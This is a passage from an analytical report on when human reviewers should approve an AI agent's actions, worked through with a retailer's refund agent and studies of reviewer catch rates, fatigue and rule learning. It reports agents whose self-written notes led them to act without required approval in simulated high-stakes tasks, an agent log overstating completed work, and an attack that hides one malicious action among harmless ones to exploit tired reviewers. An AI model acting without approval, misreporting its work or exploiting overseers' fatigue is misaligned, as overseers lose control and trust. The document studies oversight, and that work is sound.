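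Tencent's platform uses confidence in a more limited way. When the agent's confidence in its diagnosis is below 0.4, the software disables the approve button, and the operator has to write the new settings by hand. This makes careless approval harder, and an operator stays involved however confident the agent is. Ao and colleagues reject the idea of asking a person only when confidence is low, because the company must be able to trace a change that causes trouble later to someone's decision. This accountability would matter even if the agent were perfectly calibrated, though it matters more for changes to shared systems than for an $18 refund. Ao and colleagues had not yet measured the accuracy of the agent's diagnoses, so the 0.4 threshold is an untested design choice.

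To check whether an agent's confidence is calibrated, a company needs human verdicts on high-confidence cases as well as low-confidence ones. It therefore can't start by escalating only the low-confidence cases. It has to review every case for a while, or at least a random sample, and then set the confidence threshold for escalation.

### Why nearly everything needs review at first

The retailer can estimate the losses in the table of action classes before the agent handles any requests, because it knows what its products cost and what a lost customer is worth. It can't yet know the error rates. Not knowing them is the first of four premises in the case for reviewing nearly every action that changes something while the agent is new. Even a new agent can look up orders unsupervised, as long as the results stay inside the company.

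**The error rate is unknown.** Suppose the retailer doesn't know whether its agent is wrong 0.5% of the time or 5%. At 0.5%, review loses an average of $1.40 per refund, or $1,400 a week. At 5%, it gains $4 per refund, or $4,000 a week. If both rates are equally likely, the retailer should review, because the expected gain is $1,300 a week. A week of full review would also show which rate is right, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would find about three at the lower rate and about 30 at the higher. The retailer would lose at most $1,400 that week.

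Published test results don't settle the matter. Epoch AI's tests are closer to ordinary office work than most. In the October round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

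The leading models' average score of 65% is the share of requirements they met. Hong and colleagues still count it as a fail because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had handed it in, and someone would have had to find and fix each mistake. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. They did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but worse when they had to learn a standard from examples. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 was given many samples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while a staff designer produced a simple one.

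Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI capability, were among those that fell short in the November round. They scored about the same on the index, but Hong found a gap of 17 percentage points between them on the work itself. A retailer comparing only general scores would have missed this gap, so it has to measure how well an agent handles the retailer's own refunds.

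**Many of the norms are unwritten.** The retailer should test its agent on old cases before launch, but it can only write tests for mistakes it expects. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, had early access to Fable 5.2 and judged it close to expert level in much of what it did. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he adds that its remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or inventions, which makes them harder to describe. This also makes it harder for a company to test for them.

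Ao and colleagues report two types of failure that led them to keep the operator in charge. In one, the agent's diagnosis made sense on the evidence it had, but its proposed fix broke a business rule the agent couldn't see. In the other, operators made decisions for reasons nobody had written down where the agent could read them, such as an upcoming campaign or a temporary freeze ordered by a regulator. At the retailer, for example, an agent might correctly work out that a slow-selling kettle needs a lower price, without knowing that the manufacturer forbids discounts or that a television advertisement for the kettle starts on Monday.

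These failures are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The paper doesn't count how often either type occurred. Its trial of the approval process lasted eight days and covered 16 runs from two test accounts. Nine runs finished successfully, and in one run the test user never answered the request for approval. We can't estimate from this how often an operator's hidden knowledge changes the right answer. The paper does show that people running a large technical operation met both problems, even after writing nearly 9,000 lines of instructions for their agent.

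**One mistake can repeat across many cases.** An agent's errors often share a cause, but the value formula treats each one as separate. If the refund agent counts the 30 days from dispatch instead of delivery, it will make that mistake for every customer whose parcel was slow, until someone changes its instructions.

When errors share a cause, catching one early saves more than the formula predicts. Suppose all 20 of the week's errors come from the miscounted days. A reviewer who has a 60% chance of catching each one has a 94% chance of noticing the problem by its third appearance, which comes after about 150 requests, or roughly one day. If the retailer corrects the instruction that evening, it avoids the remaining 17 errors and saves $3,400. Without review, it might learn of the mistake only from complaints, which would miss customers who shop elsewhere without complaining. The calculation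 assumes that the reviewer knows the right rule, because a reviewer who also counts from dispatch will approve all 20 errors.

**Only reviewed cases yield corrections.** Customers who receive too much money seldom report it, so what the retailer can learn depends on which cases are reviewed. If reviewers see only the cases the agent is unsure about, the retailer will get no corrections for mistakes the agent makes confidently.

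Audits also produce corrections, as the retailer's random checks showed earlier, so this last premise is a weaker argument for approval than it looks. The same is true of the unknown error rate, because a reviewer auditing 200 refunds would find about six errors with the bad agent and probably one or none with the good one. Approval is better in the early weeks because it also limits the damage while the company is learning, and that damage is hard to bound in advance because the agent may repeat its mistakes. The argument is therefore strongest for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. For the 500 small refunds, full review costs the retailer a net $760 a week if the 2% estimate is right. That's reasonable for a week or two as insurance against the estimate being badly wrong, but hard to justify for a year.

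### The case for holding back less

Approval causes delays that a worried manager can easily overlook, because nobody raises an alarm about a refund that arrives a day late. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week is available for only 24% of the hours in which an agent can work, so most requests that arrive at random times will wait, often overnight or over a weekend. If the average wait costs the retailer $1 in goodwill, reviewing the average refund goes from a gain of 40 cents to a loss of 60 cents.

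Human oversight also takes substantial staff time, which Ao and colleagues estimate at 40 to 80 hours a month to keep a line of business running on their platform. They point out that this time comes from the same budget as engineering. An hour spent approving settings can't be spent improving the agent's instructions or writing an automatic check, either of which might have prevented more errors.

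Even free and instant review can do harm if the agent is good enough. Suppose the agent's error rate is 0.5%, the reviewer catches 60% of errors but also blocks 2% of correct refunds, and each refund wrongly blocked costs $50. On average, review then prevents 60 cents of losses per decision and causes about $1 of new ones, so the retailer would do better without it. As the agent improves, a larger share of the reviewer's interventions are mistakes, unless the reviewer improves too.

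Agents are also improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI system completes a real freelance project at least as well as a paid professional. The best score was 2.5% when the index began and has since reached 15.8%, with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). An approval rule that suited last year's model may not suit this year's, and Anthropic has suggested that agents could already handle more autonomy than people give them. Even Epoch, whose test results were discouraging, dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its own work.

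Reviewing everything may also weaken the review. A person who has approved 300 routine requests is likely to read the next one less carefully, but the value formula treats d as fixed. Turan simulated this approval fatigue with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer could handle 25 reviews before tiring, escalating all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a system that escalated most routine work, and never against one that escalated about a quarter of it.

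These numbers follow from the assumed rate of fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, and no human reviewers took part. Fatigue is still a credible enough mechanism to change the advice. Besides costing $2, each unnecessary review may lower the catch rate on the bank details that come later in the day.

Most of these objections apply to reviewing everything for a long time, or reviewing more than people can properly read. They apply less to briefly reviewing a small volume of work. The retailer could give the agent 200 requests in its first week instead of 1,000 and leave the rest with its existing staff. Reviewing 200 decisions takes about 13 hours, which one person can fit into a week, while reviewing 1,000 would take 67 hours and need two people. The retailer would learn more slowly and wait longer for the savings it hoped for, but someone would actually read each decision, and a mistake that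 the reviewer missed would reach a fifth as many customers.

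## How well human reviewers catch errors

The refund calculations so far are based on a reviewer catching 60% of wrong decisions. Measured catch rates vary too much for a company to rely on any such figure. In experiments with AI agents and AI-generated work, people have caught between 5% and 80% of errors, depending on who was reviewing, the kind of error and how many requests they had already answered.

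### One dangerous command in a long session

The lowest rates come from a study of permission prompts, the messages in which Claude Code asks its user to approve a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

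Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

With so many testers, chance is unlikely to have moved the overall figure by more than about two percentage points. It's much less clear how far the figure applies elsewhere. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command wouldn't have harmed them, and they may not have known what a normal command looked like in those projects. Someone whose own files were at risk might well check more carefully. Tiredness may not be the only cause of the fall during a session, since testers who clicked through carelessly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner.

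Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that its automated reviewer would replace manual approval as the default for most Claude Code subscribers. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that reviewers can become this inattentive, but reviewers at other companies may catch a different share.

The volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* stopped 45% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But each volunteer made only 12 decisions and had good reason to be suspicious, because half of the requests were unsafe. A refund reviewer who sees one error in fifty is in a situation more like that of Anthropic's testers.

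Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. The approval rate proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer of the refund agent would approve 98% of its decisions. The rejection rate doesn't measure what share of errors users catch, since they may reject a sound plan after changing their minds about what they want. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that people often give plans more thought than single commands.

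Many users stop reading prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for typed system commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

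### The refund agent with an inattentive reviewer

Suppose the refund agent's reviewer caught errors no more often than Anthropic's testers did. This is only an illustration, because reading a refund request is a different job from checking a command. At a 2% error rate and a $200 loss per error, a 13.6% catch rate saves 0.02 × 0.136 × $200 = $0.54 per decision. The review costs $2, so the retailer loses $1.46 each time, or about $1,460 a week.

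Review still saves more than it costs when the average loss per error is above about $735. If the average error cost $2,000, the same reviewer would save $5.44 for every $2 spent on review. The table compares the two catch rates for some of the earlier action classes, using the same error rates and losses as before.

| Action class | Loss prevented at 60% | Loss prevented at 13.6% | Cost of review |
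|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decide an average refund | $2.40 | $0.54 | $2 |
| Decide a refund of $50 or more | $4.32 | $0.98 | $2 |
| Decide a refund where an error costs $2,000 | $24.00 | $5.44 | $2 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | $30.00 | $6.80 | $10 |
| Change prices across the whole shop | $120.00 | $27.20 | $20 |

Checking a supplier's bank details seemed clearly worthwhile at a 60% catch rate, but at 13.6% it costs more than it saves. At the 5% rate testers had late in a session, even reviewing the refund with a $2,000 error saves only as much as it costs.

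These figures assume the retailer pays for four minutes of attention per refund. With a conventional prompt, the median decision in the volunteer experiment took 16.3 seconds, which costs about 14 cents at $30 an hour. A check that short would be worth paying for if it caught 13.6% of the errors in average refunds, at least before counting delays and false blocks. The retailer loses money when it pays for four minutes of reading but the reviewer only glances at the refund. It may lose more if it lets the agent handle riskier work because it trusts that a person checks everything.

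### Why reviewers approve wrong actions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it appears in medical diagnosis and other decisions that people make with AI, and its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

A reviewer may accept the agent's account of its work as proof that the work is right. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant had it order food and believed its log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two. In later tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying that the agent had followed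 a reasonable process. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, similarly found that software developers treat automated test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors get past reviewers. Each of 36 programmers used a coding agent to do six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Although the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, participants found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks (39%).

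Participants who missed a defect were usually still confident in the code, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 such tasks. A manager will therefore learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. Time spent was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

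Reviewers also notice approval fatigue in themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they read nothing the agent wrote and shipped it once a test passed.

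These answers are self-reported, and the Anthropic experiment suggests that people describe themselves too favorably. But the answers also show that people save their attention for certain requests. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. This is sensible as long as bad requests look risky, but the agent's refusal of a customer of eight years on day 33 looks routine.

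Salerno and colleagues warn against reading repeated approvals as a preference, since the approvals may only reflect habit or a deadline. Even people who ask to be consulted can approve actions with little scrutiny. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a simulation in which 148 actions that nobody had requested ran under rules the participants had written themselves. The participants had explicitly approved 133 of them.

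Loss of skill takes longer. Lisanne Bainbridge described it in a 1983 paper on industrial automation, "Ironies of Automation". The more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about what the system is currently doing. This leaves them least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to people who oversee AI agents, and conclude that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. In their account, an agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can follow, so its reviewer falls back on quick judgements. The reviewer then weighs evidence and does the underlying task less often, and gradually loses the knowledge that good review depends on.

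Some evidence from medicine suggests that people can lose skill when they work with AI. The software vendor Evolution AI relays a finding from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that doctors' tumour detection rates in colonoscopies fell by about six percentage points after several months of work with AI assistance. Those doctors were using AI in their own examinations, not approving an agent's actions. Office reviewers may plausibly lose skill in the same way, but the colonoscopy result doesn't establish it.

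Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. Adaptation may also be harder for new staff. A clerk who decided refunds for five years before the agent was introduced may know that some customers send the same photo of a broken kettle twice, but someone hired afterwards could approve requests for a year without learning this.

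### Experts reviewing work in their own field

The retailer mostly wants to know how well experienced staff review decisions they could have made themselves. Few experiments have tested this directly on business staff, and the closest evidence comes from studies of teachers and doctors.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers also had a list of which of the five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an AI system, and then asked for the teacher's own mark.

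When the proposed mark was too harsh and was attributed to a colleague, the teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by about 1.4 points on average. The gap was 22% larger when the proposed mark was attributed to AI. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Most of the error in the harsh case therefore came from anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has been shown, rather than from the AI label, which made the error somewhat larger.

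A wrongful refusal by the refund agent is the equivalent of a harsh mark. If the retailer's staff behave like these teachers, they will defer to the agent most when it makes this mistake, and the retailer may never hear about it. This is a guess from one classroom task, but it's a reason to measure how often staff catch wrongful refusals separately from how often they catch wrongful payments.

Wrong suggestions had a much larger effect on radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to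 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Programming skill also mattered in the test by Dissanayake and colleagues. Self-described beginners caught 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members, so their figures are rough. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A retailer should therefore prefer a reviewer who knows refunds to one who knows AI agents.

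Reviewers' knowledge matters most when an error breaks a rule rather than just looking odd. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 members of the public to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though every screen displayed those rules. Reviewers who have to apply an unwritten domain norm get even less help.

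### A reviewer's capacity

Turan's simulation, in which sending everything to a person let more dangerous actions through, depends on an assumption about how people tire. Turan sets the reviewer's reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, by the number of reviews ℓ so far:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s · max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, s is the reliability lost with each review beyond C (0.02), and r_min is the minimum reliability (0.2). If C is 25, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 15 = 70% at the 40th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

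Turan applied the formula to the 125 coding actions, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. A dangerous action can get through because the scoring software lets it run or because a tired reviewer approves it. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second, so the best share to send is somewhere between none and all.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
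|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results are simulated. The table shows how the best escalation rate would depend on a reviewer's stamina, but a company can't use it to set its own rate.

In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from about 17% to about 5%, which is consistent with the direction of Turan's curve. But Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, and acknowledges that this is optimistic. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue from a long run of prompts doesn't explain most of their failure. Fewer prompts might have kept the catch rate near 17%, but raising it further would have required some other change.

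### Ways to improve review

A company can start by asking reviewers for fewer, larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting it all for review. The four $45 refunds on one order would then reach the reviewer as a single request for $180. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with larger decisions, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors. Larger decisions can also hide details. In the volunteer experiment, some violations depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 requests with such violations when they had the best-organised evidence, the same number as with a plain log.

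There is stronger support for giving reviewers better evidence, which raised the catch rate from 45% to about 76% in the same experiment. The median decision time rose from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds, and participants found the work considerably more demanding. For the refund agent, a gain of 31 percentage points would prevent another $1.23 of losses per decision, while 17 more seconds of a clerk's time would cost 14 cents. The gain may not last through a long shift, though, because the volunteers stopped after 12 decisions and the extra effort could tire reviewers sooner.

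A clearer display doesn't always help reviewers catch more errors either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A retailer that asked its staff whether they liked the new screen could easily conclude that it worked, so it needs to measure the catch rate directly.

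Planting known errors makes it possible to estimate the share a reviewer catches. Ordinary records contain the mistakes a reviewer stopped but not the ones they approved, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from them. If the retailer plants 20 wrong refund decisions among a week's requests and the reviewer stops 12, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If the reviewer stops 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. The software must block payment of any planted refund that the reviewer approves.

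The retailer also needs to count false blocks, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate how far they agreed with an AI system's scores for teaching videos. It compared their ratings of 26 deliberately planted wrong scores, all of which a viewer could check against the video, with their ratings of 80 sound ones. Given one planted score and one sound one, the ratings would identify the planted one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

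Planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. Based on Beck and colleagues' results, a company that planted only typing mistakes might measure a catch rate of 82% while its reviewers caught only 31% of errors that break a rule. Past corrections are a good source of realistic examples, such as the refund that wrongly included the delivery charge on a late return.

It's less certain that planted errors keep people alert. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. Participants also caught more defects in the second half of the study (51% against 28%), after seeing their earlier results, although practice may explain some of that. But Beck and colleagues found that people who met three wrong figures at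 the start did no better afterwards than people who met three right ones. Encountering errors once probably makes people more alert only briefly, if at all. Telling reviewers what they missed is still worth trying because it takes little effort.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. They suggest treating a missed test as a reason for a break, a change of task or more training. Staff who expect punishment have an incentive to reject anything doubtful, which would raise the catch rate but also lead them to reject more honest customers.

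Rotation and breaks deal with fatigue itself. In Turan's formula, one reviewer with a capacity of 25 who handles all 125 actions has an average reliability of 48%, while two reviewers who share them average 77%. The company pays for the same number of reviews either way. The formula is hypothetical, and so is this gain, but the retailer can check for fatigue by comparing the share of planted errors its staff catch in the first and last hours of a shift. If the rates are the same, it doesn't need to change the rota.

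Reviewers with domain expertise should get the cases where an error is hard to see. A reviewer's background may also affect how well they resist bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. The difference could come from the cadets' training or from the kind of person who becomes a cadet. The cadets were also reluctant to follow the AI when it was right.

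Participants in that study gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same order for reviewers, to protect against anchoring. Doing this for every refund would be slow, but the retailer could hide the agent's decision on one request in ten and have the clerk decide from the order, the photo and the customer's history. This keeps the clerk in practice and gives the retailer an independent decision to compare with the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues also advise against choosing reviewers who gain from an approval or have to meet a volume target.

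Paying people for accuracy may not improve it much. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants the chance of a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, with no meaningful effect. The bonus was only £0.75, which might explain this, but many participants may also have been trying already and lacked the knowledge to do better.

In the same experiment, participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong marked fewer figures as wrong. They let more errors through but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy barely changed. If the retailer made reviewers explain every rejection so that it could learn from them, approval would become the easier choice in the same way. A short list of common reasons, with room for a sentence when none fits, would keep the extra work small. The retailer could also let reviewers reject a refund with one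 click and explain why at the end of the day.

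## Turning corrections into written rules

A reviewer's correction improves later decisions only after someone puts it where the agent will use it. Without retraining the model, the retailer can add the reviewer's note about delivery charges on late returns to the agent's instructions, or store the corrected case as an example. A programmer can also turn the note into a rule in ordinary code that subtracts the delivery charge whenever a return is late.

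An instruction takes a minute to write, but the model may overlook it or apply it too broadly. A stored example keeps the details of the case, but the model has to infer which ones mattered. Code gives the same answer every time, but someone has to define terms such as "late" exactly, and the code can't handle situations its author didn't foresee.

### Learning preferences from edits

Reviewers often change a draft without explaining why. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, CIPHER, that infers the reason. When a user edits a draft, CIPHER prompts the model to describe a preference that would explain the changes, such as a liking for bullet points. It stores this description with a numerical summary of the source document. For a new document, it finds up to five similar past documents, merges the preferences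 stored with them and adds the result to the model's prompt.

Across 200 documents, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing. Matching preferences to the type of document was essential. Two simpler methods that inferred the same preference for every document led to 20% and 35% more editing of summaries than no learning.

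In these tests, GPT-4 played the user and edited each draft to fit a preference the researchers had assigned. In a small human check, seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries and preferred CIPHER's to those of the best rival method in 73.3% of them. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a similar but simpler experiment with both simulated users and 30 real ones. With simulated users, both learning methods beat no learning after a single edit. With real people, one method produced no significant improvement across ten summaries. The other did, but only eight people used it, and they mostly cut sentences. In one case the model correctly recorded that the user had shortened the text a lot, but it didn't record the lengths, and its later summaries were no shorter. A refund agent that sees only that a reviewer changed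 $80 to $68 could learn something equally useless, so it is worth the reviewer's time to write a short reason.

Later papers build on this idea. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) infers preferences from text the user has written. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) trains the model on users' edits. *RuleChef* (2026) turns examples and corrections into rules that people can read and edit.

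Commercial products have also adopted this idea. In April 2026, Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* announced that Bugbot, an agent that looks for bugs in proposed code changes, would learn from developers' reactions to its comments. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* reports that developers had turned the feature on in more than 110,000 code repositories and that it had produced over 44,000 rules. Zhao also reports that developers now fix nearly 80% of the bugs Bugbot identifies, up from 52%, but credits that rise to the company's earlier experiments, so the benefit of the learned rules is still unknown.

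### SF Express's damage audits

The most detailed account of turning business decisions into rules comes from SF Express, a Chinese delivery company. Its auditors approve or reject appeals about who is liable for a damaged parcel and assign each appeal to a category. For *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded two expert auditors working on 555 cases, and a model drafted rules from the 476 usable records.

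The first draft was no help. On 111 test cases, five models averaged 69.2% accuracy with the rules and 70.3% without them. The team then improved the rules over eight rounds, each of which had four steps:

1. An agent applies the current rules to a batch of 10 to 20 past cases.
2. The team compares its answers with the auditors' decisions.
3. It sorts the errors by cause. A rule may be missing, it may be wrong, or two rules may conflict.
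4. It writes one patch for each cause, not one for each error. In one round, six errors had only two causes, and two patches fixed four of them.

People ran this loop first, which took about 70 hours of expert time. In an automated version, one model applies the rules and another diagnoses errors and writes patches, at a cost of $5 to $10 for eight rounds. After each round, the software reruns the previous batch of 15 cases and discards the new patches if accuracy falls by more than 2%. A net loss of one case lowers accuracy by almost 7%, so the patches would be discarded. But a patch that breaks one old case and fixes another can still pass.

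### Three hidden conventions

The loop uncovered three conventions that the auditors followed and no document described.

The first concerned liability codes. The audit system displays a parcel's current code, not its original one, so a "shared liability" code might have been there from the start, or a reviewer might have entered it minutes earlier while granting the appeal. In the third round, the team had added a rule to reject cases with the shared code because it fitted the errors they had just seen. Two rounds later, accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. The team replaced the rule with an instruction to judge by the words reviewers used for their actions, and accuracy returned to 90%. The batches were small, so the swing represents only a few cases, but the rule was still wrong to treat the current code as the original.

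The second convention was the prefix "C:" on a reviewer's comment, which meant that the reviewer was reassigning liability and so implicitly approving the appeal.

The third was that an appeal hadn't necessarily succeeded just because headquarters acted on it. If someone asked for one change and headquarters made a different one, the auditors counted the request as rejected. The retailer could face the same problem if a customer asked for a refund and staff sent a new kettle instead. An agent that learned from the order history might count this as an approved refund.

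An expert may not think to mention such habits in an interview, but they come up when someone asks why a sensible rule gave the wrong answer.

### Results against approving everything

For daily use, a human curator developed the rules into a 1,193-line Python program, making changes over 22 days. The program applies its rules in a fixed order and approves any case that none of them decides. It never calls a language model. SF Express uses the program's answers as recommendations, and an auditor still reviews every case.

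Zha and colleagues describe this as a 22-day deployment covering 3,349 cases. That total combines three test sets, two of which predate the 22 days, so it isn't a count of live decisions. The auditors had approved about three-quarters of the cases, so a program that approved everything would also score well.

| Test set | Cases | Python rules | Approving everything | Auditors' rejections the rules matched |
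|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Used to develop the rules | 993 | 79.6% | 74.6% | 39% |
| Collected just before the 22 days | 1,462 | 77.3% | 76.6% | 29% |
| A recent week, used for late changes | 894 | 76.8% | 74.6% | 34% |

The middle row is the fairest test because nobody wrote rules with those cases in mind. There the program beat approving everything by 0.7 percentage points, or about ten cases, which could easily be chance. It did better than the language model it replaced, which scored 72.7% on the first set, but that model was worse than approving everything.

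Accuracy is a poor measure here, however, because approving everything catches no bad appeals. The program caught 29% to 39% of them. Whether catching these justifies wrongly rejecting some good appeals depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

A separate test on 139 cases shows the same thing more clearly. It compared the program with Claude Opus 4.6, which was given either no rules or the refined rules as text.

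| Method | Accuracy | Auditors' rejections matched | Share of its rejections that were right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Python rules | 74.1% | 28% | 41% |
| Approving everything | 77.0% | 0% | – |
| Opus with the written rules | 77.2% | 90% | 51% |
| Opus without rules | 82.7% | 56% | 64% |

The Python rules did worse than approving everything, and the model was most accurate with no rules. Zha and colleagues explain that the Python rules were tuned to the normal mix of cases, and this set had a different mix. Under the written rules, the agent also had to uphold an earlier audit finding unless the appeal brought new evidence, but the curator had left this out of the Python. Adding it would have recovered about six points. A company that keeps its rules in both a document and a program has to check that they still match.

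The model without rules isn't clearly the best choice, though. Judging by its figures, it made roughly 14 wrongful approvals and 10 wrongful rejections, compared with 3 and 28 with the written rules. If a wrongful approval cost $200 and a wrongful rejection $30, its mistakes would cost about $3,100, compared with about $1,440 with the rules. It also scored only 43.8% on the 993 development cases, so its lead on the smaller set may not hold elsewhere.

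The case is good evidence that error analysis can uncover unwritten norms, but much weaker evidence that the resulting rules lead to better decisions than a capable model would make alone.

### How rules go wrong

The shared-code rule failed because it overgeneralised from a few cases. Agents that write their own notes often make the same mistake. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told an agent during minor clean-up jobs to stop asking for confirmation. A model judged 599 of the agent's resulting notes and rated 93% of them broader than the user's instruction.

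The researchers then gave agents these notes in simulated high-stakes tasks where they should have asked first. With a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without approval in about 80% of cases, up from less than 1% without one. Claude Fable 5's rate rose only from about 1% to 5%, so some newer models resist the problem much better. Because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, ordinary work would probably produce fewer. But notes that looked fairly narrow led to unsafe actions almost as often as the broadest ones (79% against 86%), so a manager can't tell whether a note is safe just by reading it. This is one more reason to keep permissions in the software that enforces the approval step, not in the agent's notes.

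One remedy is to wait for several similar corrections before writing a rule. Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SynAct*, an Amazon project, also choose which decisions to ask an expert about. Their software runs the same task eight times and scores each decision point by how much the agent's choice there, A, explains the final outcome, O:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

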